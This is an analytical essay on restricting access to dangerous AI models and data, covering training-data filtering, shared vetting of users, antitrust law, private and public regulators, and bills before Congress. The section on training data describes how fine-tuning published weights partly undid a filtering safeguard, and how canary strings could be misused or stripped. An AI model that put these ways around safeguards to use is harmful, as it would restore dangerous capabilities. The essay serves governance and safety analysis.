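| Someone can refuse or withdraw it | Yes | No | Can refuse a copy, but not withdraw it | No |
| Substitutes are poor | For some months | No, since any copy will do | Until someone repeats the experiments | No, since any copy will do |

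The fourth test is the hardest for data to meet. The blogger guywj, in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, distinguishes a stock of data, such as a finished archive, from a flow that somebody keeps renewing. The essay is about how countries could bargain for AI access, but the distinction applies here too. Ukraine lets American partners train models on millions of drone combat videos without taking copies away. Changes in electronic warfare soon make old footage less useful, so the partners have to keep coming back. A virus's genome, by contrast, can stay useful for decades, and a laboratory that has sent out a copy has little influence over the recipient.

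A laboratory could still adopt the other half of Ukraine's arrangement and have researchers analyse the data on the laboratory's own computers. This is hosted access again, with a dataset in place of a model. The laboratory would also have to check what researchers export, because the weights of a model trained on the data could contain some of the knowledge in it.

### Keeping dangerous data out of training

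*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes controls at several points between the people who produce data and the developers who train on it. Sellers would verify who was buying large or sensitive datasets. Developers above some threshold would report their training data to an outside evaluator, protect it from theft, and filter out harmful material before training. The paper also considers licences and background checks for the most dangerous datasets.

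Their most unusual proposal is the canary token, a random string of characters that marks a document as dangerous:

1. The producer puts the string in the document.
2. The producer registers the string with a regulator.
3. The regulator privately tells AI developers about it.
4. Developers search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it.

This would cost little and might prevent many accidents. It would offer much less protection against a developer who wants the material, since they could use the list of strings to find it. Someone who copies a document can also delete the string. Another problem, which Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model outside the rules could generate dangerous data for training other models.

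Biosecurity researchers writing in *Science* in 2026 proposed sorting biological data into five levels, like laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover a small amount of data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous, such as results showing which changes make it spread more easily. This seems a sensible way to limit the burden on ordinary biology, though it can do little about data already on the internet.

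These controls are worthwhile only if a model trained without the data is less capable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered dangerous biology out of the training text for some of them. The filtered models were much less capable in that subject and no worse in unrelated ones. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards for open-weight models had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

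Evidence from a DNA model is less reassuring. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, and the model was poor at predicting their genomes. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then trained the published weights further on genomes from 110 viruses that infect people. The model got better at predicting the genomes of human viruses it had not seen, so training on a dataset small enough to email had partly undone the safeguard. Predicting these genomes better is still a long way from designing a working virus.

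The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different kinds of model and measured different abilities. Leaving hazardous data out of training limits a model's capability and, unlike a filter on a server, still has some effect after the developer publishes the weights. It works best against people who cannot get the missing data, so filtering training data and restricting access to that data depend on each other. Filtering probably protects less against hacking, because writing exploits takes largely the same programming knowledge that ordinary customers want.

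### Common vetting and defectors

Developers and laboratories could save work by vetting applicants jointly. Roughly 200 organisations have taken part in Glasswing. If each sought restricted models from five developers, separate vetting would take 1,000 checks, while a shared body would need only 200. Songwriters came together to make the same saving on contracts. The saving would matter most to small defenders, such as a hospital with two IT staff, which might manage one application but not five. The same body could vet biologists who want both a restricted model and restricted data.

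A collecting society could also share the names of users whom a member had refused, as cloud companies could. Mistaken refusals would be common in cybersecurity, because a consultant testing a client's network sends much the same requests as a criminal attacking it. A quick appeal would therefore be especially important.

Neither measure affects a holder who stays outside the common body and gives the file away. The risk also grows with the number of holders. If each laboratory with a dataset has a 5 per cent chance a year of leaking it, losing it to thieves or publishing it, the chance that at least one will is 14 per cent with three laboratories and 40 per cent with ten. The common body should therefore approve people for hosted access wherever it can, and hand out as few copies as possible.

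Companies can also have good commercial reasons to publish model weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips, which spread it much further. If every other developer refused to publish, the one that did would attract even more attention, much as BMI gained from the boycott of ASCAP.

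Yet Moonshot and Z.ai do not seem indifferent to misuse. Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability, and Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Such companies might agree to delay publishing their weights even if they refuse to keep them private. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* shows that the company already offers a new model through its own services before it publishes the weights. For K3.1 Pro, the interval was about eleven days. If Moonshot had waited three months longer, defenders would have had about eight months instead of five before anyone could download a rough equivalent of Mythos 5, unless another developer published one first.

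## Who could lawfully refuse access

Moonshot can delay publishing its own weights without asking anybody. If it and its competitors all agreed to wait three months, their customers could argue that the agreement broke American antitrust law. Cloud companies that shared refusals would run the same risk. A body that refuses people on safety grounds therefore needs legal authority. This could come from an agreement among the owners or suppliers, from a state that recognises the body as a private regulator, or from a statute that creates a public agency.

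The body would also need reliable records, funding that doesn't depend on approving applications, an appeals process for applicants, and some protection against capture.

### When competitors refuse together

A company can usually choose its own customers, but the Sherman Act of 1890 restricts agreements between competitors. If competitors agree to refuse the same customer, their agreement is suspect because it removes the alternatives that the customer would have had under competition.

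A good motive doesn't by itself make a joint refusal to supply lawful. Radiant Burners, which made a gas burner for heating homes, alleged that the American Gas Association had denied it a seal of approval after tests that rival manufacturers influenced, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The association presented its tests as a check on safety and durability, but the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 1961. Cloud companies that supplied chips only to developers with a safety certificate from a jointly run scheme would be in much the same position as the gas companies, though courts now examine the reasons for some joint refusals more closely.

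In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a safety defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

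Collecting societies offer little guidance on who could lawfully refuse access. The consent decrees let ASCAP and BMI pool their members' rights on condition that they license anyone who applies, and a body set up to refuse some applicants could not meet that condition.

Suppliers face much less legal risk if they share facts but decide separately. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them detect fraudulent orders, because they had not agreed how to treat the customers concerned. Take the earlier example of a dangerous applicant who tries five cloud providers, each with an 80 per cent chance of recognising him. Suppose that after the first refusal the other four receive a warning, and each then has a 95 per cent chance of turning him away. His chance of getting access somewhere is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^4), or about 35 per cent, compared with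 67 per cent if the providers share nothing and 20 per cent if the first refusal binds them all. Separate decisions would keep about two-thirds of the benefit of a binding blacklist.

### A slowdown in court

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

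Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. In a longer version of the story, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, about the pressure not to slow down alone.

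American law gives successful antitrust plaintiffs three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that the companies' agreement to slow down made each subscription worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber would have lost $1 a month. Their combined losses would be $120 million a year, so the companies would owe $360 million for each year of the slowdown.

Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement to hold back products. A signed document setting speed limits would be much stronger evidence, so the companies could weaken their defence by making their promises more precise.

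The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. The Associated Press version in *Fortune* adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This fits a long-standing rule that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals.

### A waiver or a letter

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", not to join the companies' discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

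Other officials were hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for conversations. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

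In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, partly because the engineers' case may forbid it and partly because other social aims could then be used to justify other restraints. One respondent was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

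Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The MPEG-2 patent pool obtained one in 1997. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, describes several existing routes to joint safety work and argues that companies already have more room for it than the debate suggests.

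A guidance letter from the department does not prevent customers from suing, so it would not have kept the September plaintiffs out of court. Only legislation could reliably prevent such suits. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or warnings about suspicious customers, where the legal risk is modest, but not for an agreement to withhold models.

### Bargaining by the people who supply the data

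People other than the owners of chips and models could also refuse together. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain with AI companies through organisations that represent them.

Vincent and colleagues start from the same problem that makes a BMI licence hard to price. Competition would push the price of information towards zero, because copying it costs almost nothing. Whoever can gather and process information at scale therefore captures most of its value, while the people who produced it have little reason to produce more. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, because it extracts value even from the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. They want producers to gain enough market power to restore the price.

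In negotiations, the representatives could restrict what developers do with a model trained on the data and require reports, as well as secure payments from future income. For example, a coalition of scientific publishers could license its journals only to developers that screen requests about pathogens. Collecting societies' current AI licences contain few such conditions.

Sellers who fix terms together face the same antitrust law as buyers or cloud companies do. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition authorities to clarify or expand the joint bargaining that the law allows, with "safe harbor" rules that also cover data protection. They add that American states might help through *Parker* immunity, which exempts restraints imposed by a state itself from federal antitrust law. The doctrine comes from a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that restricted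 raisin sales.

A state cannot simply give an industry that immunity. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the board had no immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. To be immune, a data coalition or a safety board run by AI companies would need public officials who could review and overturn its decisions.

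Even with immunity, the coalition would have the same incentive as a collecting society to grant access. Suppose 10,000 writers could share $50 million from a developer that rejects their condition on military use, or $30 million from one that accepts it. Insisting on the condition would cost each writer $2,000. Some would gladly pay that, but a majority might not. The coalition would also have to control enough data that a developer couldn't do without it, so Vincent and colleagues urge producers to publish in ways that stop companies from taking the data without negotiating.

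They prefer this to relying on regulators alone, because AI companies have political influence and national rules are slow and hard to coordinate. This criticism of regulators is fair, but the coalition needs help from the same governments before it can bargain safely, so AI companies could lobby against the safe harbour too.

### A regulator that developers choose

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a private regulator with public backing:

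1. A statute lets the government authorise private bodies, as many as it thinks fit, and oversee them.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and submit to its supervision.
3. The body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
4. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims, which are private lawsuits for harm, when customers misuse its models.

Nobody would have to join these bodies. They would supervise whole companies, including models used only internally, because Ball thinks thresholds for individual models quickly become outdated. He wants several bodies so that they can try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They could also pass safety information between developers, which he says companies cannot do directly without antitrust risk.

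A developer's incentive to join depends on how much liability it expects. If it expects a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over a customer's misuse, protection is worth $100 million a year, and it would accept expensive supervision to get it. A small company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the same protection is worth at most $200,000 a year. The companies with the least to lose, which may include reckless ones, therefore have the weakest reason to join.

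Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which developers pick the most lenient body. These safeguards have some force because the government could withdraw authorisation from a body that approved everyone. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $3 million a year, but is 5 percentage points more likely to lose its authorisation. If the developer would then lose protection worth $100 million, the expected cost is $5 million and the stricter body is the better choice. The threat of withdrawal fails if the government rarely checks, or if developers can move to another body before losing their protection.

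This regulator can refuse a certificate, but the developer can still release the model without one. Ball does not expect any system to control all AI development and aims for "a modicum of order". In 2025 he thought that the benefits of frontier open-weight models probably outweighed their additional risks, but that this could change.

Another objection is that a developer protected from lawsuits over misuse has less to lose when it occurs, so the standard of care has to prevent at least as much harm as the fear of being sued would have. Nobody can yet compare how much harm each would prevent, because no authorised body exists.

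### Three bills in Congress

A public authority could refuse access to developers who never volunteered for supervision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

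| Proposal | Powers that distinguish it | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, so the least prescriptive | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

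The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill to set uniform national rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The SAFE AI Act followed an outline that three members of the House released on 19 November, as the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

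When the regulator is short of staff, requiring approval has a different effect from a power to block. Suppose developers finish 40 advanced models in a year and the regulator can examine only 25. If every model needs approval, 15 wait. If the regulator must act to stop a release, developers may release 15 unexamined. The MONITOR Act therefore contains the strongest power to refuse, but would also do the most damage to harmless developers if Congress underfunded the regulator. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

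All three proposals concern models, not their users. A regulator could stop a company from releasing a model. If it approved a hosted model, the company would still decide which customers to vet or reject, as Anthropic does with Mythos, though the regulator could make such vetting a condition of approval. The regulator could not stop a company in China from publishing weights there.

### A duty to serve

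Some legal scholars would regulate the largest AI systems as public utilities, like electricity and water. In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen takes up this idea for training data. She argues that the dominant AI companies' huge datasets are becoming infrastructure on which many other activities depend, and that governing AI requires governing those datasets.

Cohen finds the utility model helpful but too narrow, because it mainly covers access to infrastructure and its outputs, not how companies build the infrastructure or where they get the inputs. A commission could guarantee every household electricity at a fair price without asking whether the power station burns coal. Likewise, it could give every start-up access to Google's training data without asking how Google collected the data or what they contain. Cohen argues that AI models present fiction as fact and produce antisocial output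 partly because of how companies collect data and what the data contain. Her framework would also require companies to disclose how they assemble data and would limit harmful ways of doing so.

Her criticism concerns the quality of the data, but the model has another weakness for an institution that must refuse some customers. A utility normally has to serve everyone in its area who pays, much as ASCAP has to license every bar. But a gas company can cut off a house with a dangerous leak even if the owner has paid the bill, so utilities are a better precedent than ASCAP for combining a general duty to serve with refusals on safety grounds. A customer's plans for an AI model are much harder to detect than a gas leak, which an engineer can find with an instrument.

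### Records, fees and appeals

| | Private collective | Recognised private regulator | Public licensing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Strong if suppliers are few, but open to antitrust suits | Can refuse a certificate, but developers can stay out | Can forbid a release by law |
| Source of data | Members' own records | Records that developers agree to open | Compulsory reports and evaluations |
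| Who pays | Members or applicants | Probably the developers it supervises | Taxpayers, or fees set by law |
| Appeal | A panel the members set up, or a lawsuit | The body itself, then its government overseer | A review inside the agency, then a court |
| Capture | By its largest members | By developers looking for leniency | By lobbyists and politicians |

A private collective has the best records, because cloud companies already log every chip-hour and model hosts log every request. A public authority can get the same records only if the law compels companies to hand them over, and it needs staff who can tell when something is missing. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI draft, would help. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outside checking has already begun without a new statute. A White House body called the SI Force has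 given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Any of the three could charge for examining an application and keep the fee whatever the result. If the fee is $500,000, a regulator that approves 20 of 25 applicants and one that approves 10 both receive $12.5 million. This removes the direct reward for approving applicants, but private regulators still have an indirect one, because a rejected developer can take next year's fee to a competitor. Public funding avoids that problem but depends on Congress, which can weaken a regulator by cutting its budget.

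Appeals against a refusal have to work differently from appeals in music. A bar can play ASCAP's songs while a court sets the price, and pay the difference later. Letting a developer release a model while it appeals would defeat the purpose of refusing, particularly if the release includes the weights. The developer must therefore wait, and if the model would earn $2 million a day, a 90-day appeal would cost it $180 million. A short deadline, written reasons and a reviewer who doesn't work for a competitor would matter more here than in a dispute over royalties.

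### Would refusal protect the leading companies?

Critics say all these schemes would entrench the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

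Established companies have used private safety bodies against competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied. AI companies in a collective could similarly vote against a new competitor or a cheaper type of chip.

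Whether a speed limit helps the leader depends on how its designers write it. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability test and a rival's scores 90. If the limit caps everyone's improvement at 10 points a year, the rival can catch up only if the leader improves by less than that. If the limit is instead a ceiling of 110 on next year's scores, the rival can gain 20 points and draw level.

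Lawmakers can also spare small developers by tying requirements to size, as the original FRONTIER Act did. This addresses the complaint about the cost of compliance, but being small should not protect a developer with a dangerous model from being refused access.

Amodei's supporters can point to the evaluators Anthropic accepted before any law required them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the wider pace of progress. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A company's account of its own sacrifices is weak evidence, but outsiders can at least check its commitment to evaluators.

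A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers complicates the accusation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the leaked text much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. A company trying to exclude rivals with strict rules would be unlikely to propose weak ones. But weak rules can also help an incumbent by preventing stronger ones that would bind it. A captured public authority could therefore refuse too rarely as easily as too often, and the firms with the most to gain from either would also know the most about the models.

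The best reply to the objection is to keep competitors out of the decision. Companies could supply records and technical advice, but officials with no stake in the result would decide whom to refuse, and a court would review their reasons. This would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the government would impose the restraint. The leading companies would still have considerable influence over the law itself, and they may lawfully seek that influence together.
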